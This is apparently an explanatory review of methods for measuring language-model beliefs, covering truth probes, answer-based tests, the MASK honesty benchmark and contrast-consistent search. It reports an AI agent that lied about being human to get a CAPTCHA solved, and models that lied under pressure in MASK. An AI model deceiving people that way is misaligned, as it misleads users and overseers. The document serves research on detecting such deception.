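# Measuring whether language models believe statements

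## What it takes to measure a belief

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and research assistants on these models, which sometimes make false statements. Sometimes this happens because the model lacks the right information, but in other cases there are signs that it had the information and produced a false statement anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a way to find out whether a model takes a given statement to be true. Since about 2022, they have proposed, tested and criticized several methods.

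Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, define the task as determining whether a given model believes a given statement to be true. One of their motivating examples is an agent built on OpenAI's model GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps programs off websites) by claiming to be a human with poor eyesight. The agent had written in its working notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot, so a reader of the notes could see the mismatch between what it said and what it believed. A measurement of belief would reveal such a mismatch even without notes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, add more everyday users, such as a student learning a new subject or a government office that relies on summaries a model wrote. Developers would also benefit, because the way to fix a model that gives a wrong drug dose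 depends on whether the model lacks the fact or has it and fails to use it.

Philosophers dispute whether language models can have beliefs. In most of the experiments, "belief" means whatever internal state would make a model treat a statement as true.

One of two ways to measure that state is to ask the model whether the statement is true and record its reply or the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False". In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single hidden number, a degree of belief, from the model's outputs alone and check whether it lets an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found that it does for highly capable models. The weakness of this method is that a model can answer a question about its beliefs without using anything like a belief. As Levinstein and Herrmann put it, the model only needs to answer in a reasonable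 way that accords with its training.

The other method is to read the numbers that the model computes while it processes the statement. The results can differ from the model's answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six models negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Classifiers using the internal numbers separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. But several of the models, in versions not yet trained as assistants, made little use of that information when answering. Someone who looked only at those answers would have concluded that the models could not distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

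### From a sentence to a list of numbers

Take the statement "The city of Paris is in France." The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The pieces need not mean anything. For example, a common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). For each token, the model then looks up a list of numbers that it learned in training.

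These lists pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a new list for every token from the previous lists of that token and the tokens before it, so the new list can reflect the context. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose first list may carry features of both the animal and the sport. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, later layers may drop the animal features. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

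The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. If the words and the full stop each count as one token, the Paris statement has eight tokens, which makes 8 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, a little over a million. Researchers usually look at one activation at a time, so they have to choose a token and a layer.

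There is good reason to read the activation at the end of a statement. Information flows only forwards through the sentence, so the activation at "The" is the same whether the statement goes on to place Paris in France or in Peru. Only at the end has the model processed everything it needs to judge the statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, therefore read the activation at the final full stop. Levinstein and Herrmann tried both the full stop and the word before it, found little difference, and used the word. Reading a single token could still miss something, because a model might spread its judgment of the statement over several tokens. Poulis and colleagues concede that their method would not rule this out.

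Researchers choose the layer from experience, because there is no comparable argument for which one to use. *How Context Shapes Truth*, a study from January 2026, compared four kinds of classifier on several models and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and data set. Poulis and colleagues tested every layer, because a result from one layer may not hold a few layers further up.

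*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why a model trained to predict text might learn to separate true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, a model that can tell which kind of text it is in will predict the rest of it better. The researchers trained a one-layer model on data with this property. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, and much later came to separate true statements from false ones along a straight line in its activations. This makes a truth signal plausible in larger models, but a toy model cannot establish that they acquire it in the same way.

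### Training and scoring a probe

These classifiers are called probes. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Azaria and Mitchell later trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether statements were true.

To train a probe, researchers collect statements and give each one a label, true or false. They run every statement through the model and save the activation, h, of the last token at one layer. The model itself does not change, and the probe never gets the words. It has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, which gives w·h, and then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

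p = sigmoid(w·h), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the weights were w = (2, −1). A statement with h = (1.5, 0.5) gives w·h = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and p is about 0.92. A statement with h = (−1, 0.5) gives −2.5, and p is about 0.08. Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that p rises for statements labeled "true" and falls for the others. Poulis and colleagues take 1,000 such steps per probe. They first subtract the average training activation from every h, so that the dividing line, where w·h = 0 and p = 0.5, runs through the middle of the data. The trained weights w have as many numbers as an activation, so they define a direction in activation space, which is the truth direction if the probe works.

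A probe has to be tested on statements it was not trained on. Poulis and colleagues use a set of 1,594 city statements, with 1,116 for training and 478 held out for testing. A probe with 4,096 weights and only 1,116 examples can fit almost any labelling of those examples, including one made by coin flips, so its score on the training statements means very little. Using a weighted sum as the probe also helps, because it can succeed only if the model already represents the information in an accessible form. A more elaborate classifier might compute the answer itself from partial information.

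The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test statements that a probe puts on the correct side of 0.5. With equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing scores 50%. But accuracy depends on where the threshold is set. If a probe gives every true statement 0.4 and every false one 0.3, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, even though it scores every true statement above every false one.

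AUROC avoids this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so the imaginary probe gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a shift like the one in the example. When a probe trained on plain statements was applied to text in chat format, its scores all moved up or down together, but its direction still separated true statements from false ones. Laubrock explains that a general leaning towards one answer cannot produce an AUROC well below 0.5, since it affects all items alike. An AUROC that low means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones.

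Transfer is how well a probe trained on one set of statements classifies a different set, such as statements about Spanish vocabulary after training on statements about cities. This is a harder test than classifying held-out statements about cities, because features specific to the city statements no longer help.

Researchers also compare the directions themselves using cosine similarity, which for two directions w and v is w·v divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0, so a value of 0.3 is much higher than chance would produce. Directions with a low cosine similarity can still transfer well. For example, if all true statements sat at (1, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1), the directions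 (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each classify every statement correctly, even though their cosine similarity is 0. This is a reason to report both transfer and cosine similarity, as Poulis and colleagues do.

### What a high score can mean

Levinstein and Herrmann explain their worry about truth probes with a stock example from image recognition. If every cow in a classifier's training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier can learn to tell them apart using the ground instead of the animal. It would then label a cow on a beach "camel". The ground is a confound because it correlates with the labels in the training data.

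The statement "The city of Paris is in France." is true, and the person who compiled the data set labelled it true. The model presumably takes it to be true. The wording is also likely, because Paris and France often appear together in the model's training text. A probe that outputs 0.98 for this statement could be responding to any of these four facts, but it is meant to measure only the third, the model's belief.

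A data set's labels can differ from the truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data set includes the statement that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann say is not unambiguously true. Training fits the probe to the labels, so wherever a label is wrong, a probe that tracks what textbooks repeat will score better than one that tracks the truth. Labels can also differ from the model's beliefs. If a model has learned from its training text that some small town is in the wrong country, a perfect belief probe would correctly report that false belief and be marked wrong. Experimenters limit this problem by using facts that the model has almost certainly learned.

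Familiarity is harder to control for, because people write true statements about cities far more often than false ones. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that a large model, LLaMA-2-70B, assigns to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France." and −0.63 for the same kind of statement with "not" in it. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns France a higher probability than any other country.

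For example, suppose a dataset has 50 true and 50 false statements about cities. In 45 of the true statements and 5 of the false ones, the country often appears beside that city in print. A probe that reads only this familiar pairing, and outputs "true" whenever it is present, would get 45 of the true statements and 45 of the false ones right. With 90% accuracy, it would look to most people like a decent truth probe.

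If we then insert "not" into every statement, each true statement becomes false and each false one true, but the pairings stay the same. The probe still outputs "true" for the 50 familiar pairs and "false" for the 50 unfamiliar ones, and is now correct for only 5 in each group. Its accuracy drops to 10%, far worse than guessing. This is more informative than a score near 50%, which could mean that the probe had found nothing in the new statements. A score of 10% means that the probe is still detecting whether the pairs are familiar rather than whether the statements are true.

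In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of the statements, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. In later layers, probes trained the same way handled both kinds. The early failure therefore shows that the probes at those layers had learned something other than truth, but it doesn't prove that the model lacked a truth signal.

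A reversal can happen even without a language model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers only on the words and letter sequences of statements, to find out how much of a probe's score could come from wording alone. On comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", the classifiers were 97 to 99% accurate, probably because a statement that begins with a small number and continues "is larger than" is usually false. When Garg trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", accuracy was 0%. But on city statements, accuracy was near chance, partly because Marks and Tegmark, who built the set, drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. As a result, ending in "China" doesn't indicate whether a statement is true.

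Garg's check takes little effort and is worth running on any data set, but it cannot rule out that the city probes are reading familiarity. A classifier trained on a thousand or so short sentences does not learn which cities and countries usually appear together, but the language model has learned this, and the probe reads the model's internal activations.

A better remedy is to train on both statements and their negations. On the 100 invented statements and their 100 negations, the familiar-pairing probe gets 90 of the statements and 10 of the negations right, or 50% overall, so training no longer rewards it. This works only against confounds that negation leaves unchanged. Common belief changes along with truth, since most people believe that Paris is in France and that it is not in Australia. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed"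 using simple, uncontroversial statements, and adding more negated city statements would not change that.

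## Asking the model: tests based on answers

Anyone who can use a chatbot can ask it whether a statement is true, without a training set or access to its activations. But answers have confounds too, since many things besides belief can change a model's answer from "true" to "false". Researchers designed most of the more elaborate tests to remove a particular confound.

### From a reply to a probability

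A model's reply to a prompt such as "The city of Paris is in France. True or false?" may depend on the phrasing of the question, the order of the two options, or a general bias towards one of them. The reply can also vary by chance, because a chatbot usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Training as an assistant affects how a model answers as well as what it gets right, so it may hedge, or agree with a user who has already given an opinion.

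Reading the probabilities directly removes the randomness of sampling an answer. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.03 and "False" 0.01, with the other 0.96 spread over line breaks and words like "It" or "Yes". Researchers usually keep only the two answers and divide each by their sum, so "True" gets 0.75. Unlike a one-word reply, this score shows how close the decision was. But here it is based on only 4% of the total probability, and the method produces a score even when the model is much more likely to write something other than "True" or "False".

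A few-shot prompt reduces this problem. The researcher puts several statements with their answers before the one to be judged, and the model continues the pattern, giving nearly all its probability to "True" and "False". It may still be biased towards one of them. For example, if it gives "True" a probability of 0.8 after true statements and 0.6 after false ones, a threshold of 0.5 classes them all as true. The usual remedy is calibration. The researcher replaces the statement with a meaningless filler such as "N/A" and uses the probability the model then gives "True", about 0.7 in this example, as the threshold. Another option is to pick the threshold that splits the set in half, but this requires knowing that half of the statements are true.

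The solved examples add a confound, because the model can infer from them what sort of answer the labeller wants. If one example marks "Humans have five senses" as true, the model has some evidence that the answers follow school textbooks.

### Checking answers against each other

If a model takes a statement to be true, it should give the same answer when the question is reworded, and it should accept what the statement implies. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested both. They used models with about 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and first trained them to judge statements and answer questions. A consistent model should name the same team for "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" The models' answers matched 69.5% of the time on one set of such rewordings and only 25.8% on another.

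Hase and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers respected implications. When the models had correctly accepted a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", they were right about a consequence, such as "A viper has a brain", 85.6% of the time. But they could have learned the two facts separately, so the researchers also checked the contrapositive. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models did so only 16.5% of the time.

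A model that judged every statement in isolation and got 85% of them right would be right about 85% of the consequences. It would also reject 15% of the original statements, which are true, regardless of its answers about their consequences, so it would pass the contrapositive test about 15% of the time. The measured scores are so close to these that they give little reason to think the models connected the statements at all. Hase and colleagues also adjusted a model's weights to flip a single answer. Other answers flipped too, and the researchers could see no reason why those changed and others did not.

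A high consistency score isn't enough to show that a model believes its answers, since a model that answers "true" to everything never contradicts itself when someone rewords a question.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as having a belief only if its answers are consistent. The researchers asked each model a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, added two indirect questions. If the answers conflicted, they recorded that the model had no belief. Larger models were consistent more often. The researchers then raised the same matter in a situation that gave the model a reason to mislead someone, for example by asking it to write a press statement, and counted a lie whenever the result contradicted the earlier answers. Among the models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%. When the researchers later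 removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its statements had been honest, its reports agreed with their verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

This is good evidence that pressure changes what models assert, but weaker evidence about what they believe, because MASK defines a model's belief by its neutral answers. If a model gave the same false answer in every neutral setting while some internal state marked it as false, MASK would count the answer as an honest mistake.

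Requiring identical answers may also be too strict, since people contradict themselves too. Smolin and Wilder therefore treat each answer as a noisy measurement of a single degree of belief. In one of their three settings, the model reads a patient's data and then answers sixteen prompts, including how likely the patient is to have kidney disease, whether to order a test, and whether to take bets at various odds. In capable models, the answers about likelihood predicted the decisions well, and vice versa. For the best models, asking directly for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

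Wording still mattered for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder described the same choice in three ways: act if the probability is above one third; act knowing that a missed case is penalized twice as heavily as a false alarm; or take a bet that wins two points or loses one. Anyone maximizing the expected score would act whenever the probability was above one third in all three versions. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet, while the strongest showed almost no such difference.

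They also found that the answer depends on what the model has just written. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a single case was due to which piece of reasoning came before the question. So "what does this model believe about this patient?" may have no single answer until the model has reasoned in one direction or another.

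### When the probe and the answer disagree

Probes have often been somewhat more accurate than the same model's answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined whether, when the two disagree, the probe reveals what the model knows and the answer is a lie.

They used two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions: yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true and false assertions written by crowdworkers (CREAK). To get the model's answers, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two options, without solved examples in the prompt. Their linear probe used the last layer's activation at the end of each question and answer. They also tried a weighted average of the two methods. The table gives the percentage correct, with a dash where averaging did not improve on the probe.

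| Questions | Model | Answers | Probe | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues sort the disagreements between the probe and the model's answers into three kinds. In confabulation, the answer is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "deception", both are confident, but the probe is right and the answer is wrong. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the answers do better on others. They keep "deception" in quotation marks because deceiving someone also takes an intention to mislead, which can't be inferred from a disagreement between two numbers.

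Only "deception" fits the idea that the model knows the truth and lies, and it was rare on BoolQ and SciQ. On both datasets, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. If the probe showed what the model believed, then whenever only the answer was right, the model would have been trying to lie and told the truth by accident.

Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration, meaning that a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. Answers given with 70% confidence, for example, should be correct 70% of the time. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, but its answers were well calibrated only on SciQ. Suppose the model answers 100 hard questions very confidently and gets 40 right, while the probe stays near 50% confidence on every question and gets 52 right. The probe is 12 points more accurate but unsure of every answer, so in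 this case there is no hidden knowledge for the model to lie about.

CREAK did produce a substantial number of "deception" cases, but the models' answers there were barely better than chance, which suggests that the prompt was ineffective. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and think better prompts would likely change the results substantially, especially on CREAK. The comparison was also uneven, because the probe was trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without that training. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but still trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

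*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the confidence that a forecasting model writes at the end of its reasoning. The two separated correct forecasts from incorrect ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But forecasts that the model gave with 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for the written confidence and 4.4 for the probe. The probe gave a better estimate of how sure the model should be, but there was no sign that the model held a different opinion from the one it wrote.

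Calibration cannot explain everything, though. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge by ranking answers. For each question, they collected up to 1,000 different answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. The score is the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. Like AUROC, it depends only on the ranking, so better calibration alone cannot raise a probe's score.

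In one example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. The model's most likely answer was "BMW", with a probability of 0.76. BMW has an engine called B58. The researchers then showed the model one answer at a time and asked whether it was correct. It gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being true, 0.98. The probe scored both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, so it ranked all eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer correctly. Ranking by the probability of "True" got five of the pairs right, and ranking by the probability of writing the answer got three.

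Across 1,700 questions and three models, the probe scored on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based test. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is the best evidence here that a model can have information that its answers don't express. But the probe again had training examples, which the output-based tests did not. Ranking an answer first also doesn't show that the model takes it to be true. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would have called the correct answer false. The finding is also poor support for the claim that models lie, because nobody gave these models a reason to mislead, and failing to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts looks more like being unable to recall a name.

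Researchers can also train a probe to detect lying directly, by telling a model to be honest in some conversations and deceptive in others. If the model always obeys, the lies and the instruction to lie occur in the same conversations, so the probe may learn to recognize the instruction rather than the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) controlled for this by inserting responses that made no claim about the fact in question, and so could not be lies about it. The probes still distinguished conversations with the honest instruction from those with the deceptive one. On responses that the model wrote itself, they did not rank actual lies consistently.

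### Which question the model answers

All these tests depend on the model answering the question it was asked, and the KaBLE benchmark shows that models can easily fail to do so. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built KaBLE in *Belief in the Machine* to test whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions in 13 tasks.

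In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. When X was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* misdescribed the test when it reported that the models had "failed to correct the false belief". An answer is scored as correct if it confirms that the user holds the belief.

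*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, August 2026) repeated this task with ten open-weight models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "believe", the models were on average 28 points less accurate when X was false than when it was true. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", the models were instead 14 points less accurate when X was true.

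The reversal makes sense if the models were checking whether X was true. Someone who doubts a true statement is mistaken, as is someone who believes a false one, and in both cases a model that checks the fact would tend to answer "No". The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Another language model classified 9,000 samples of this reasoning and found fact-checking in 43% of them. When X was false, the models answered correctly 25% of the time if they had checked the fact and 76% of the time if they had not.

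That is only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. They added a sentence telling the model that "your job is not fact checking" and that it should answer the question about the user's stated belief. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81%. It fell to 37% when the instructions told the model to check the facts first. So the models could already do the task, but had mostly been answering whether the statement was true. Without the added sentence, results varied widely between models. With "believe", Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of the false beliefs and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed 33%. The study did not include closed commercial models or longer conversations.

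KaBLE tests which beliefs a model ascribes to a user, so a low score does not mean that the model lacks beliefs or confuses its own beliefs with facts. If anything, the errors are indirect evidence of the model's own judgement, because a model can't go wrong mainly on false statements unless it can tell many of them from true ones. Treating a question about belief as a question about fact may even be harmless when measuring the model's own beliefs, since a person who is asked "Do you believe it's raining?" normally looks out of the window and says whether it is.

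### Asserting and believing

An answer of "true" is evidence of belief only if what a model asserts is tied to what it takes to be true. Human conversation has such a tie. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though this could easily be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing. The problem is that asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it.

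In October 2026, *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognize that it is odd to assert something and then deny believing it. It asked 12 models whether sentences made sense when an imaginary speaker, Robin, said them sincerely. The models accepted sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" less often than ordinary sentences and more often than plain contradictions, as people do. Changing the wording made little difference, so the models had not just memorized one phrase. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding the second half as a comment, acceptance rose by 40 points on average, and by 53 when the models reasoned first. Reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit Robin to believing it, and most of the models answered accordingly.

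The researchers then asked the models what Robin would be likely to say in various situations. In one, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes it isn't. Nearly all the models predicted that Robin would say it isn't safe. Their predictions fit the view that people assert what they believe, even against their evidence.

When the models had to infer Robin's situation from Robin's words, however, their answers often broke this rule. Many answered that Robin might say "It is safe, but I don't believe that" in the walkway case, even though they had ruled out that sentence when asked what Robin would say there. Letting the models reason first made such mismatches more common. Their written reasoning suggests that this happened because some model families applied what they had learned about Moore's paradox. These families mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases.

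So these models have learned that an assertion expresses a belief, at least for speakers like Robin. But their own assertions may not express beliefs. A model could have learned the rule from philosophy texts, just as it learned Moore's name, and still answer "true" for any of the other reasons that affect its answers.

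## Finding truth without labels: contrast-consistent search

An ordinary probe doesn't depend on a model's answers, but it does depend on labels written by people. It learns the labellers' mistakes along with the truth, and nobody can label a question that no human can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both. They expected few other features in a model's activations to follow this pattern, and much of the later dispute is about whether they were right.

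### How the method works

The researchers take a yes-or-no question and write out both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of these is true, but the probe is trained without a label showing which. The researchers run the model on both texts and save the activation of each text's last token.

One text in each pair ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so a probe could give opposite outputs for every pair by detecting only that word. To prevent this, contrast-consistent search subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". If some number in the activation is 5 after every "Yes" and −5 after every "No", it becomes 0 everywhere. A number that depends on whether the answer is correct still varies after the subtraction, because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

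The probe is again a weighted sum (plus a constant) put through a sigmoid. Call its output p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training looks for weights that minimize the sum of two penalties, or losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two outputs towards 0. The table shows four possible results for the cat question.

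| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, Burns and colleagues average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row this gives 0.85, so the answer is that cats are mammals. The last row gives 0.15, the opposite answer, with the same total loss, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the probe gives true statements high numbers or low ones. In their tests, they computed the accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure, which uses the test labels. They also describe a way to decide without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them should be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that the probe puts the joint statement in is then the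 false group.

### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common-sense questions, all recast as choices between two answers. They compared CCS with the models' zero-shot answers, given without solved examples in the prompt, and calibrated those answers so that each option was chosen half the time. The averages exclude one model because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, the zero-shot answers 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels 83.7%. CCS beat T5's answers by almost 13 points but did 2 points worse than RoBERTa's. It was also about half as sensitive as the zero-shot answers to the wording of the prompt.

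The researchers then tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers at the start of the prompt, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models barely reacted, and correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect. The strange opening may therefore have confused UnifiedQA, rather than leading it to give wrong answers when it knew the right ones. None of the tests involved a model that was lying.

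Another of their results raises a doubt about the logic behind the method. They subtracted each "No" activation from its "Yes" partner and used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, to find the direction along which these differences varied most. This approach uses neither the consistency loss nor the confidence loss, yet it was right 70.1% of the time, so most of the method's accuracy seems to come from the pairs themselves.

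### Why other features satisfy the losses

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize both losses without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has outputs that always add up to 1, so its consistency loss is zero. One of the outputs is always 0, so its confidence loss is zero too. Its final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which equals h, so in this example the probe reports only whether the number of letters is even.

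Their second proof starts from any trained probe and replaces its outputs p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any chosen set of questions. The pair (0.9, 0.2), for example, becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The original confidence loss would change, but only because it measures how close the outputs are to 0 and ignores how close they are to 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.1 for both pairs. With this correction, one can turn the probe into any classifier by flipping its answers to some of the questions, without changing its loss.

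These proofs establish which probes would have a low loss, but not which one training will find. For example, a weighted sum of activations may be unable to compute whether the number of letters is even. CCS could still find truth if it is the most prominent feature that fits, and Burns and colleagues had argued that truth is often prominent. Only experiments can show whether CCS does find it.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

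Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS and PCA on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each text contained a review and said that its sentiment was positive or negative. Both methods classified the reviews well on the plain texts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the pairs and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. They had trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and many of these now separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

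This is puzzling because both members of a pair end in the same word, yet the probe has to give them opposite outputs. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain this by proposing that models may represent combinations of features as well as single ones. For example, a combined feature could be 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. It has opposite values in every pair, as the losses require. Its average over the "positive" texts is 0, so subtracting averages doesn't remove it.

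Reviews in real datasets don't end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted the opinion of a character, Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative" at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, Alice's opinion had to be repeated several times to get a similar effect. The probes may not have been detecting an opinion, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe that checked whether Alice's word matched the word in the answer would produce the same results.

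In a subtler version, Alice gives no opinion on the text being classified. The prompt only explains, with examples, that she dislikes capitalism and answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company. Almost half the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies and gave correct answers on the rest. PCA probes mostly gave correct answers, so a distractor doesn't always mislead a probe.

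The researchers also found that telling Chinchilla to take questions literally made the probes more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They argue that the instruction shouldn't matter if the probes detect knowledge. This objection seems weaker than the others, because an instruction can change what the model computes about a question as well as what the probe detects.

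### Too many good probes

A replication posted on a research forum in 2023 tested CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes, so CCS was finding something the datasets had in common. But probes with random weights were about 75% accurate on some of the easier datasets, partly because the scoring keeps the better of two accuracies, so no probe can score below 50%. Random probes are therefore a fairer baseline for CCS than random guessing.

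The replication also trained a series of 20 probes, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy hardly fell, and on UnifiedQA the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. If each probe's direction might represent the model's beliefs, the losses give no reason to prefer one over the others.

On new questions, the probes often broke the rule that had motivated the method by rating "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false. They could still get the answer right by rating the correct one higher. The total loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe gets by outputting 0.4 for everything. Farquhar and colleagues report something similar about *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), which changed the losses and got better accuracy from probes whose outputs clustered around 0.5. Such outputs are hard to read as probabilities that a statement is true.

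The results on GPT-J also depended on how the text ended. Adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse at the last layer, but didn't affect probes trained with labels. CCS did much better eight layers earlier, probably because the last layer mostly holds information for predicting the next token, which after "That's right!" has little to do with the question.

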